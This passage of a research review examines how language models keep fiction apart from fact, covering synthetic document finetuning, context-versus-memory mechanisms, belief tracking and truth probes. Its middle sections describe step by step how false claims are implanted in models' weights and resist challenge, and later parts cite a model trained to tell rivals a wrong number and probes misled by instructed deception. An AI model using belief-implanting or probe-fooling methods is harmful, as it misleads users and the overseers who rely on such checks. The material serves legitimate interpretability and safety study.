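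Training does not reward the model for predicting the retrieved values itself, so it does little to make the model memorise them. The study compares these models with conventionally trained models of the same design. It tests how well they predict text, how precise their factual statements are, and whether they can forget facts on request, but it does not have them write stories.

The design would suit such a test well. Researchers could disconnect the database and ask the model for the next scene of "The Frog Prince" and of *Wolf Hall*. The model might still write the fairy tale well, since the database holds facts about named things and the knowledge that frogs swim would still be in the weights. It would probably do worse on the Tudor novel. A connected database could also cause problems, because a model that looked up the tower's location during Anna's story would receive "Paris".

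Merullo and colleagues (2025) took trained models and removed the components of the weights that seemed to serve mainly for reciting memorised text. The edited models recited much less of their training data. They also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but they could still find an answer in a document they were given, and their logical reasoning held up.

This separates stored knowledge from the use of context. It is close to the missing half of a double dissociation, which would be a change that ruins factual answers but spares stories. But Merullo and colleagues did not test storytelling either. Finding an answer in a document is easier than writing a scene, which requires details the document doesn't contain. For example, an edited model might place the tower in Rome but be unable to name the river that runs through the city.

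### Learning from invented documents

Which abilities a model gets from different texts is a separate question from whether it stores what it learns as real or invented. *Dracula* and a guidebook both contain sentences about Transylvania, and a model could learn from both without recording which sentences were fiction.

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) uses invented events to test how models learn facts. The researchers had GPT-4o invent each event, list the people and places involved, and write about it as a news article, a social media feed, an encyclopedia entry, a corporate document and a blog post. They avoided fantasy and science fiction, so the documents look like ordinary web pages. GPT-4o also wrote questions about each event and tried to answer them without the documents, so that the researchers could exclude questions that could be guessed from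 general knowledge.

Researchers continued the pretraining of several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture in which 5% of the texts were about invented events and the rest came from the web. The models became better at answering questions about these events, although their training included the documents but not the questions. In an earlier attempt with 50% or 100% invented text, the models memorised documents word for word, and the researchers saw no stage at which the models could use the facts in a new form.

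Models improved least when trained on the structured lists of people, places and details, and more when trained on the varied documents. They apparently learn facts better from text that varies its wording. For the same reason, they might learn a fact better when it appears in many different novels than when it is stated plainly in a table.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues are cautious about how much of the improvement comes from learning particular facts. Some of their results suggest that the models learned what GPT-4o's inventions are generally like, which would help them answer a multiple-choice question even if they could not recall the event. They also distinguish remembering a text's facts from remembering only its style. The 1902 election in Roland and So's experiment is a good example of remembering only the style.

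None of the invented documents were labeled as invented. A model trained on them had no more evidence against them than against a real news article, so it unsurprisingly learned from them in the same way. The harder cases are texts that contradict what the model has already learned and texts that are labeled as false.

### Implanting a false claim

Synthetic document finetuning uses invented documents to make a model treat a chosen false claim as true. Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* classes it as a way of editing a model's knowledge. The fullest tests of whether it works are by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. Their method has three steps:

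1. A language model expands the claim into a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true, with background and consequences.
2. The model writes tens of thousands of documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. The researchers finetune the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

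The first step is much like what an author does before writing a novel. According to Slocum and colleagues, the description is useful because it can settle questions a reader would have about the claim, such as whether the year would still have the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. The ordinary web pages in the third step and the tag at the top of each invented document keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

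Researchers implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news to what they call egregious falsehoods, such as one about gravity. One milder claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers looked for three signs of belief: whether the model used the claim in other tasks, whether it defended the claim under pressure, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements.

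The finetuned models passed most of the behavioural tests. A model with a false belief about cakes applied it when writing code for an oven. Models also kept to their claims when the researchers told them they had been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, and when a second model argued against them for four turns. By contrast, models given a claim only in their instructions used it readily but often dropped it when challenged. Direct edits to the weights, which can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, rarely carried over to other tasks.

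Egregiously false claims were less stable across contexts. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A person solving an exercise in someone else's invented physics might do the same.

Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. It classified most of them as true and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers then looked for a stricter probe that could distinguish implanted falsehoods from all true statements, including true facts implanted the same way. In a smaller model, this probe detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the invented news dated after the model's original training and three of the five claims about earlier events.

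The stricter probe partly picked up activity that normally accompanies hypothetical scenarios. A model that stored a false claim as a hypothetical would be doing something close to what Nichols and Stich describe in people, who keep the premises of a pretence separate from their beliefs. But the probe also responded to how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do. Slocum and colleagues accept that the probe may have detected this difference in style rather than disbelief.

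*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the more general doubt that a finetuned model may be playing the part of someone who believes an implanted claim, or may believe it only in some contexts, and that researchers can't rule this out any better for implanted beliefs than for ordinary ones. The doubt is fair, but it applies equally to a model's belief that Paris is in France. If the tests are good enough to show that a model knows ordinary facts, they also show that plausible falsehoods can have the same status in the model.

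Training a model on false facts seems to do limited damage to its other knowledge. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, Llama-3 8B's control beliefs remained largely stable after this training, compared with the other categories of belief.

### Warnings and pretence

Readers of a novel, unlike readers of a synthetic document, know that it is invented. Slocum and colleagues tested whether giving a model the same information would stop it from absorbing the claims. They began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they used a longer notice that also summarised the false claims and explained exactly what was wrong with them. In a third, they labelled each document a fake from "Makebelievistan".

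The notices weakened the models' belief in egregious claims. They had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, and the models went on to state as fact what every training document had labelled as false. The models could understand the label, since they easily identified it when asked whether such a document was trustworthy. Putting the notices in training conversations instead of documents gave the same result.

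Marsh and Fazio's readers also repeated a story's errors despite warnings. In both cases, the reader or model had little reason, apart from the warnings, to reject the claims it accepted.

An instruction to pretend worked much better. Slocum and colleagues wrote conversations in which an assistant treats the false claims as true. At the top of each, they listed the claims, stated that they were false, and told the model to act during the conversation as though they were true. After training, they questioned the model without this instruction. Its answers no longer reflected belief in any of the claims, plausible or not.

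Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed a part of the model that handles role play and left its ordinary, truthful persona alone. This is a natural reading, and if it is right, models have something like the barrier between pretence and belief that Leslie posited in children. The barrier would operate when a model takes part in a pretence, but a label on someone else's text would not be enough to trigger it.

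A more mundane explanation requires no special capacity for pretence. The false claims were at the top of every conversation, so the model could repeat them from the context, and storing them in the weights would have improved its predictions very little.

This explanation doesn't fit all the results. The longer notice on the documents also put a summary of the false claims in the context, yet the model still believed the plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues also put the instruction to pretend, which again listed the claims, at the top of documents instead of conversations. It prevented belief in the egregious claims and reduced belief in the others on one test, but did not prevent belief in all of them. So neither having the claims in the context nor being told to pretend was enough. The full effect appeared only when the false statements were also part of an assistant's side of a conversation.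 To separate the causes, researchers could train on the same conversations with an instruction that tells the model to pretend but doesn't list the claims.

Novels in pretraining data are documents, and few begin with an instruction to the reader. These experiments therefore suggest that a model will absorb plausible details from fiction even when the text is clearly fiction. The effect may be smaller for real novels, however. A claim in these experiments appeared in 40,000 documents that agreed with one another, while a minor novelist's mistake about sextants appears once, among many texts that get it right. A famous story is repeated as often as an implanted claim, but reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries on the web also discuss it as a story.

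### "Real or fictional?"

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether something exists. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* to find out whether implanting false claims harms a model's general ability to tell what is real. They took the test from *Grafting* (Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper about transplanting beliefs from one version of a model to another.

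The model receives a question such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional?" and the beginning of an answer, "It is". The researchers read off the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word and calculate

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

Each p is averaged over three wordings of the question and three sets of instructions. The model's score, called reality separation, is the average p for 24 real things minus the average p for 24 fictional ones. A perfect score is 1, and a model that couldn't tell them apart would score 0. Taking the difference removes any general preference for the word "real".

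They used two sets of fictional names. One contains famous names, such as Hogwarts, Gotham and Sherlock Holmes, and the other contains names made up for the purpose, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River. They paired each name with a real one of the same kind, such as orrenite with olivine and the Ondari with the Irrawaddy. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the same distinction in its test statements. A model's training data probably includes Quahog, the Rhode Island town in the cartoon *Family Guy*, but it cannot include a town that researchers have just invented.

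Sutradhar and Roger tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after synthetic document finetuning. The figures after finetuning are averages over 25 copies of the model, each trained on documents about a single false claim.

| | Original model | After finetuning on one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, famous fictions | 0.992 | 0.925 |
| Separation, invented names | 0.938 | 0.620 |
| Average p for famous fictions | 0.002 | 0.063 |
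| Average p for invented names | 0.008 | 0.343 |
| Average p for the real partners of invented names | 0.946 | 0.963 |

Separation for invented names fell from 0.938 to 0.620, a large drop for training on one false claim that usually had nothing to do with minerals or rivers. The last two rows show that the drop came from the finetuned copies being much more likely to accept invented names, such as orrenite and the Ondari, as real. Their confidence that olivine and the Irrawaddy exist was the same as before, and they still classified Hogwarts as fictional almost every time.

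So the training did little harm to what the model had stored about real things or famous stories, but it changed how the model treated unfamiliar names. That change is reasonable, since the 10,000 training documents confidently described something unfamiliar that always turned out to be real. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer who looked only at those would not have noticed the difference.

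The original model's high score may not show that it can detect invented names. Nearly all the real partners in the test are things a model could have read about, such as the Bodleian Library and *Wolf Hall*, so a model could do very well by answering "fictional" whenever it did not recognise a name. That policy would fail for a real village that hardly anyone has written about. Adding obscure real names to the test would show whether the original model was answering this way. If it was, the finetuned copies had partly replaced one flawed way of answering with another.

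The models' internal activity supports the idea that the copies had become more credulous. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates this activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" just after the model read a claim. In the original model, the average was 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. In a copy finetuned on one false claim, the average for that claim fell to 0.006. For false claims the copy wasn't trained on, it was 0.324, so the copy still registered them as false, but less strongly than the original did.

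Sutradhar and Roger's main project was a single model that accepts any claim in a marked place in its instructions. They trained it on documents about roughly a thousand claims, putting the relevant claim in the marked place above each document. Although it was trained on many more falsehoods than the copies that had learned only one, it kept a separation of 0.842 for invented names, well above their 0.620.

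Announcing each claim in advance was not enough for this. When Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on the marked documents alone, it often asserted the claims even when the marked place was missing. They had to add ordinary questions with the original model's own answers, some with no claim in the marked place and some with an irrelevant one. The model then had examples of both when to use the claims and when to set them aside. A novel contains only examples of using its premises, so a model has to get examples of setting them aside from other texts.

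## When a story contradicts what the model knows

A story that a model is asked to continue often contradicts facts stored in the model's weights, because few stories match the real world exactly. To study what determines whether the model's output follows the text or the stored facts, researchers have mostly used single false sentences, which are easier to control than stories.

### Recall, copying and competition

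In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small, a very small early model, on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can finish with "Apple", which it has to recall from training, or "Google", which it can copy from the prompt. It favored the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

Ortu and colleagues followed both answers through the model's twelve layers by checking how strongly the internal activity at each word favoured one or the other:

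1. In the early layers, activity at the word "iPhone" favours "Apple", because the model has begun to recall what it has stored about the subject. The false answer is strongest at the word "Google" itself.
2. Attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, carry both answers to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.
3. After the fifth layer, the false answer pulls ahead, and its lead grows.
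4. The most active heads all draw on the word "Google", even those that help the true answer. They help it mainly by suppressing "Google", and add little support for "Apple".

On this account, a true answer wins largely because the model has blocked the copying of a false one.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and in Pythia 6.9B, a larger model. They also found that, although the prompts were supposed to cover only facts the model knew, GPT-2's first choice was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000, even without the false sentence. The 96% figure may therefore overstate how often copying overrides a fact the model has stored firmly.

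Their other changes to the experiment matter more for fiction. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", support for the false answer fell markedly. Much of the original effect apparently came from the model completing a sentence it had just seen. Novels seldom repeat their premises word for word, so a storyteller can't rely on this effect. The heads were also much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, a more modern model. One head strongly promoted the false answer, but many supported the true one.

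### A single control

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for where in a model it is determined whether an answer comes from the context or from the model's own knowledge. They gave models a false context such as "The capital of France is London", followed by a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. A model scored a point only if it answered Paris when told to ignore the context and London when told to listen to it. This measure, called pair accuracy, tests something close to what a reader of fiction needs, the ability to answer questions about both the story and the real world.

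They finetuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on this task and then searched its 32 layers:

1. They ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied the output of attention components from one run into the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer.
2. The answer from the context did not become likely until after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to settle which source to follow, and later layers to fetch the answer.
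3. They looked for a single direction in the activity at layer 16 that carried this decision.
4. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the model's position along that direction themselves.

If h is the model's activity at the last word of the prompt and u is the direction, with length 1, the edit replaces h with

h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu.

The first two terms keep everything except the position along u, and c sets the new position. Minder and colleagues set c to 6 for context and −6 for memory.

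The finetuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83% with this edit and 95% with the written instruction. The same direction worked in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had no training on the task. The chat model scored 73% with the edit and significantly less with a written instruction alone. It could evidently answer from either source but did not reliably use the one it was told to use. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in a Gemma model and a Mistral model.

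The control worked best when the model could copy its answer from the context. In arithmetic problems, models did better when the context contained "(5 + 1)/2 = 7" than when it contained only "5 + 1 = 8" and they had to work out that (5 + 1)/2 was now 4. Fiction often requires this kind of inference. To name the river in Anna's story, the model must combine the story with what it already knows, so neither setting of the control fits the task. Minder and colleagues call for new tests in which a model has to combine the two sources as well as choose between them.

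### Whether models use such a control unaided

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) question whether editing a model's activity shows how the model usually chooses between these sources. Cutting a lamp's cable turns it off, but doesn't show how people usually turn it off. Similarly, an edit may push a model towards one source along a direction that the unedited model hardly uses.

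To test this, the researchers kept a false claim the same and changed only how much authority it had. In one prompt, the grass was definitely purple, and in another, this was an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, followed the confident version 90% of the time and the rumour 14% of the time. The researchers then found a direction that separated the two kinds of prompt, using examples in which the claim was true and so didn't conflict with what the model knew. Pushing the model far along this direction raised its agreement with the rumour to 76%.

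They then tried a gentler change at eight layers, giving the rumour prompt the confident prompt's natural value along that direction, and vice versa. The two swaps together closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in OLMo, another open model. These percentages add the effects of both swaps, so two complete reversals would score 200%. On average, each swap moved Qwen's answers only about a third of the way towards those for the other prompt. Random directions had almost no effect, so this direction does contribute to the model's choice, but much of that choice must depend on something else.

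The direction also generalised less than a single control would. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from materials closed 57% of the gap, but one learned from colours closed 9%. For facts about states and countries, a direction learned on one topic could identify a claim's authority on the other almost perfectly, but changing it at any single layer hardly affected the answers.

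These results make it less likely that a single switch controls every choice between context and memory. They don't refute Minder and colleagues, who varied an explicit instruction rather than the authority of a claim. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites further evidence against a single switch from Li and colleagues (2025), who found that a slight change in the degree of conflict can make heads that favour the context favour memory instead, and vice versa.

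### When facts leak into the story

Models usually follow a false statement when it is the only source they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed the context at least 94% of the time, even for the group of facts with the highest certainty. A model that only had to repeat where Anna's tower stands would therefore rarely answer incorrectly.

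Reasoning from a false statement is harder than repeating it. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compares people and models on three kinds of logic problem. In one, they judge whether an argument is valid. The argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that does not follow, since things other than flowers also need water. People tend to accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion, and the models showed the same bias. In the Wason selection task, a puzzle about how to check whether a rule holds, both did better when the rule was realistic than when it was arbitrary. On the easiest task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the content made little difference.

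The models in that study are now old, but other models have shown the same bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews later studies that found it in multiple-choice problems and across various rules of propositional logic. A storyteller would make the equivalent mistake by accepting a turn of events because it is plausible in reality, when the story's premises imply a different one.

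*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested models on multi-step problems that, like naming Anna's river, require both a counterfactual premise and stored facts. The models generally struggled and often answered from stored knowledge alone. Simple finetuning didn't reliably fix this, and it often damaged the models' stored facts.

Length adds to the difficulty. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) uses open-ended "what if" questions about long chains of events and warns that an answer can sound plausible while drifting away from the premise, skipping a step or reversing cause and effect. According to *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), neither special prompts nor training on counterfactual examples has solved the problem, particularly for deductions that take several steps. A model may therefore place the tower where the premise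 puts it in the first paragraph, then have Anna stroll along the Seine in the fifth.

Stored knowledge can also make it hard to tell whether a model has understood a text. A model may answer a question about a true passage from memory without using the passage, or get a question about a false passage wrong even though it understood every sentence. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) recommends using invented things in such tests. For example, "Bigos is a stew" becomes "Zorg is a stew", so the model has no stored knowledge that could supply or contradict the answer. These questions test whether a model can learn from a story, but they leave out the conflict with stored knowledge that makes a story like Anna's difficult.

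### The user's beliefs and a character's beliefs

Suppose a user writes, "I believe that bats are birds. Do I believe that bats are birds?" The right answer is yes, even though bats are not birds. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can distinguish fact, belief and knowledge. The version published in 2025, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

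These models could handle false beliefs when someone other than the user held them. Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release about the published study. For beliefs attributed to a third person, as in "Mary believes that", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models.

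The contrast suggests that the newer models could represent a false belief well enough but treated a user's mistake as something to correct. According to the press release, models tended to correct the facts when they should have acknowledged the belief. That is a reasonable habit for an assistant, since a user who thinks bats are birds may want to be corrected, but it gives the wrong answer when the question is about what the user believes. The habit would do less harm in fiction, where mistaken people are usually characters described in the third person. Suzgun and colleagues did not test stories, so their results don't show how a model treats a mistaken first-person narrator.

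Characters in a story can also be wrong about their own world. If Anna swaps the red scarf in a box for a blue one while Tom is out, Tom still believes the scarf in the box is red. A model asked what Tom expects to find has to retrieve the colour linked to Tom, even though the text mentions blue more recently. Attention makes this possible by letting the model draw on earlier words as it writes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) calls the operations that models use to track characters' beliefs "lookbacks".

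*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) proposes a compatible account, in which the model uses the same slot in its activity for what a character believes and what is real in the story, and separates the two by how it routes information to and from that slot. If so, a model needs no separate store for beliefs that are false in the story, such as the workspace that Nichols and Stich posit for pretence in people. However, the study covers only the difference between characters' beliefs and their world, not the difference between fiction and fact.

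The study also included a harder case, in which one character knows the truth and the model must report what she thinks another character believes. The text mentioned both colours in random order, so the model could not succeed by copying the latest one. Models without assistant training failed at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters, and gave the true colour. Models with assistant training passed at about 7 billion parameters and above, and the largest made no errors. According to the study, the models that failed may still track the belief internally without showing it in their answers.

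Tests of this kind come from psychology, and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes a debate about whether they measure the same ability in models as in people. One reason for doubt is that a model can answer one question about a scene correctly and miss another that depends on the same reasoning. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a strict score that counts all the variants of a question together. GPT-4 had the best score in 2023, at 12.3. GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, and people score 87.5. Recent models are much better than earlier ones at following who knows what, but still less consistent than people.

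### When the story leaks into factual answers

A model would make the opposite error if, after reading Anna's story, it answered an ordinary question about Paris as if the tower had moved. Direct evidence about fiction is scarce, so most of what researchers know comes from other kinds of text.

Even irrelevant text can disrupt a model's factual answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2024) on six models. A model might correctly name the director of *The Dark Knight* when asked directly. But when an unrelated passage came first, such as one about medieval poetry, the models disregarded their learned answer in over 60% of cases. They seem to have looked for the answer in the passage, as a student might in a reading test. They had not picked up a false belief from the passage, since it did not contradict the answer.

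Longer reading may have a different effect. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures a model's stated beliefs and chosen actions before and after material builds up in its context, including when the model is only reading or doing research and nobody is trying to persuade it. As the title indicates, the measured beliefs can change. However, these changes occur within the context, and a model that starts a new conversation without that material has the same weights as before.

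A title, a genre or an obviously invented character can also give a model reason to keep a story separate from its factual knowledge. That would fit the weaker effect of labelled fiction in the study by Lampinen and colleagues. Sutradhar and Roger put false claims in the instructions to Qwen3-8B, under a label presenting them as facts. On simple questions, the original model adopted the claim as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. When it went along with a claim, it almost always named the prompt as the source, much as a reader might say "in the story". This is good evidence that the model can keep labelled claims separate from its own knowledge, but it does not show what happens after a forty-page novel whose details are plausible and unlabelled.

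### Practice with altered documents

Models may fall back on memory partly because they have had little practice setting it aside. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, describes training meant to give them that practice. The team started with 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, technical standards and game manuals, and had a language model rewrite them with new names and numbers. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly from memory, but scored almost zero after the standard was rewritten, because what it remembered clashed with the new version.

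The researchers then generated questions and had a stronger model answer each one with and without the altered document. They kept a question only if the answer with the document met at least 60% of the marking criteria, the answer without it met at most 30%, and the two scores differed by at least 40 percentage points. This removed questions that a model could answer from memory. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on the resulting 9,625 examples, and then with reinforcement learning on the same questions.

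The test was CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that require a model to apply the rules and facts in a long document. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion.

| | Original model | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with fictional or unclear contexts | 17.5% | 31.1% | 32.9% |
| Tasks with public documents | 9.0% | 12.2% | 14.1% |
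| SimpleQA, a test of factual recall | 20.9 | 18.7 | 20.4 |

Training on altered versions of real documents raised accuracy by 15.4 percentage points on fictional documents and 5.1 points on public ones. The model had apparently learned a general way of working from a text, which it could apply to texts with no real counterpart. The difference between the two gains is hard to interpret because the tasks with public documents may have been harder. The team also labeled the documents as public or fictional through its own rough audit, which counted a few unclear cases as fictional.

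The last row bears more directly on whether the capacities are separate. Accuracy on fictional contexts nearly doubled, while factual recall fell by half a point. This resembles a single dissociation, and it is a better outcome than the damage to stored facts that Yamin and colleagues reported. But the improvement was in using a document, and CL-bench doesn't test whether a model can write a scene, a motive or a plot. A model could learn every rule of an invented legal system without being able to write an interesting story about a trial.

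### Two sources and two kinds of truth

It is tempting to treat a control that switches between context and memory as a switch between storytelling and factual knowledge. In Anna's story the two coincide, because the false location is in the context and the true one is in the weights. In other cases they come apart:

| | The answer is in the context | The answer is in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| True in a story | A new story names its heroine's home town | Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street |
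| True in the world | A news report names this year's football champions | Lima is the capital of Peru |

A model set to follow memory could still answer questions about Sherlock Holmes, and one set to follow the context would give correct answers from an accurate news report. The control found by Minder and colleagues distinguishes the table's columns, memory and context, while the rows separate truth in a story from truth in the world. Their experiments show that a model can draw on two sources, and that changing a single direction can often determine which one it follows. Because storytelling and factual knowledge each use both sources, this doesn't show that they are separate capacities.

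## How truth in a story and truth in the world are represented inside a model

A model that writes "Anna looked up at the tower and the rest of Rome" might represent the tower's location as true, as false but required by the story, or as true in one respect and false in another. Because the text would be the same in each case, researchers try to tell these possibilities apart by training truth probes on the model's internal activity, and their conclusions depend on what those probes measure.

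### Building a truth probe

The usual recipe, which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) follow in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has five steps:

1. They collect statements and label each one true or false. One of their sets has 1,594 statements about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and half of them are true.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activity in one layer at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, this activity is a list of 4,096 numbers.
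3. They average the lists for the training statements and subtract the average from every list.
4. They fit one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.
5. They test the probe on statements that they held back.

If h is the activity for a statement, μ the average and w the list of weights, the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true is

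p = σ(w·(h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with an average of (2, 1) and fitted weights of (1.5, −1). If "The city of Paris is in France" produces the activity (3, 0.5), subtracting the average leaves (1, −0.5). The weighted sum is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so p is about 0.88. If "The city of Paris is in Japan" produces (1, 1.5), the same steps give a sum of −2, so p is about 0.12.

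The probe's list of weights is the truth direction. The probe's answer depends only on a statement's position along that direction, so changes in activity at right angles to it don't affect the answer.

Most studies report how often a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. This score, the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a fully reversed ranking. Other studies report accuracy. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues (2024) that reached 94% accuracy on clear-cut statements using activity in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B.

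### What a probe may pick up instead

A high score shows that a model's activity differs between two groups of statements, but that difference may not be truth. The probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on city statements was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. In those layers, it had probably detected whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only in statements without negation. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

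"Paris is in France" is true, but it is also a more likely sentence than "Paris is in Japan", so a probe meant to detect truth may detect plausibility instead. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) uses a dataset from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that contains only non-factual text, labelled by whether the model assigns a token high or low probability. A probe trained on that dataset learns plausibility, which makes it a useful comparison for a probe meant to detect truth. The difference matters for fiction because a well-known plot detail can be very likely as text but false about the world.

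The wording of the statements may also reveal their labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score achievable from simple features of the input without the model, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from the whole input. The probe's share of the range between them is (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor). In one artificial task, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share rose from 78% to 82%. The lower score was therefore not evidence that the model had lost information. Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies, one of them about truth, and concluded that the input text largely explained some of their claims but not others.

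Contrast-consistent search (Burns and colleagues, 2023) needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Truth meets this condition, but so do "most people believe this" and "Anna believes this". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Farquhar and colleagues that an arbitrary feature can satisfy the method's criteria equally well.

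Schouten and colleagues describe work by Zhu and colleagues (2024), who gave models short stories whose main character might be mistaken. Simple probes could recover both what the character believed and what was true in the story. Stories are full of coherent points of view, so a researcher who found only one of these could easily mistake it for the model's representation of what is true in the world.

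A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect the expected answer, and for fiction this is the most troublesome alternative explanation. Assistants are usually expected to tell the truth, so a probe trained on ordinary answers can't distinguish the true answer from the one the situation calls for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates the two with a game in which the prompt contains a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the right number and a rival the wrong one. One version of Gemma 2 9B, trained with rewards for playing well, gave every rival the wrong number. A probe trained only on exchanges with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on exchanges with rivals, which means its ranking was almost completely reversed.

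A probe trained on both kinds of exchange recovered the number perfectly from the same activity, so that score alone does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples and may only have found a copy of the number from the prompt, so the experiment does not show that the model has a general sense of truth. It does show that a probe can be badly misleading when the right answer and the true answer are always the same in its training examples, unlike in Anna's story, where they differ.

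### Frodo and the boiling point of water

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, included fiction among the kinds of truth they probed in Llama 3.3 70B. They used five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical, such as a conclusion that follows from two premises
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
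- ethical, such as "I told the jury the correct information", where "true" means that the behaviour is generally considered right.

The data included 4,000 ethical statements adapted from an existing dataset. A language model wrote about 1,200 statements of each other kind, in true and false versions. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on and also worked well on the other four kinds. A probe trained only on statements like the one about boiling water could therefore distinguish true statements about the plot of *The Lord of the Rings* from false ones.

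Probes transferred much worse when the true answer differed from the expected one. In one dataset, ordinary true and false statements came after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies, because the user had asked for false ones. A probe that tracked only truth in the world would score near 0, and one that tracked only the expected answer would score near 1. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55, so they followed neither consistently. Ying and colleagues mention a related finding from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), that probes follow a model's instructed output rather than the truth when the model is told to deceive.

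A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including the pretence. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for a general truth direction that narrower training fails to find. But this direction classifies true statements as honest in one setting and as lies in another, so it does not represent truth in the world. It is closer to a measure of whether the model is giving the answer it should.

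To find out whether anything specific to each kind of truth was left, Ying and colleagues removed the shared directions one at a time. They trained a probe, deleted its direction from the activity, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. In all, they removed

- five directions shared by all the domains
- three shared by every kind of truth except the ethical
- six shared by definitional, empirical and fictional truth.

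New probes could still separate true from false within each kind, but they performed close to chance on the others. So the model's activity contains both shared directions and specific ones, including some for fictional truth alone.

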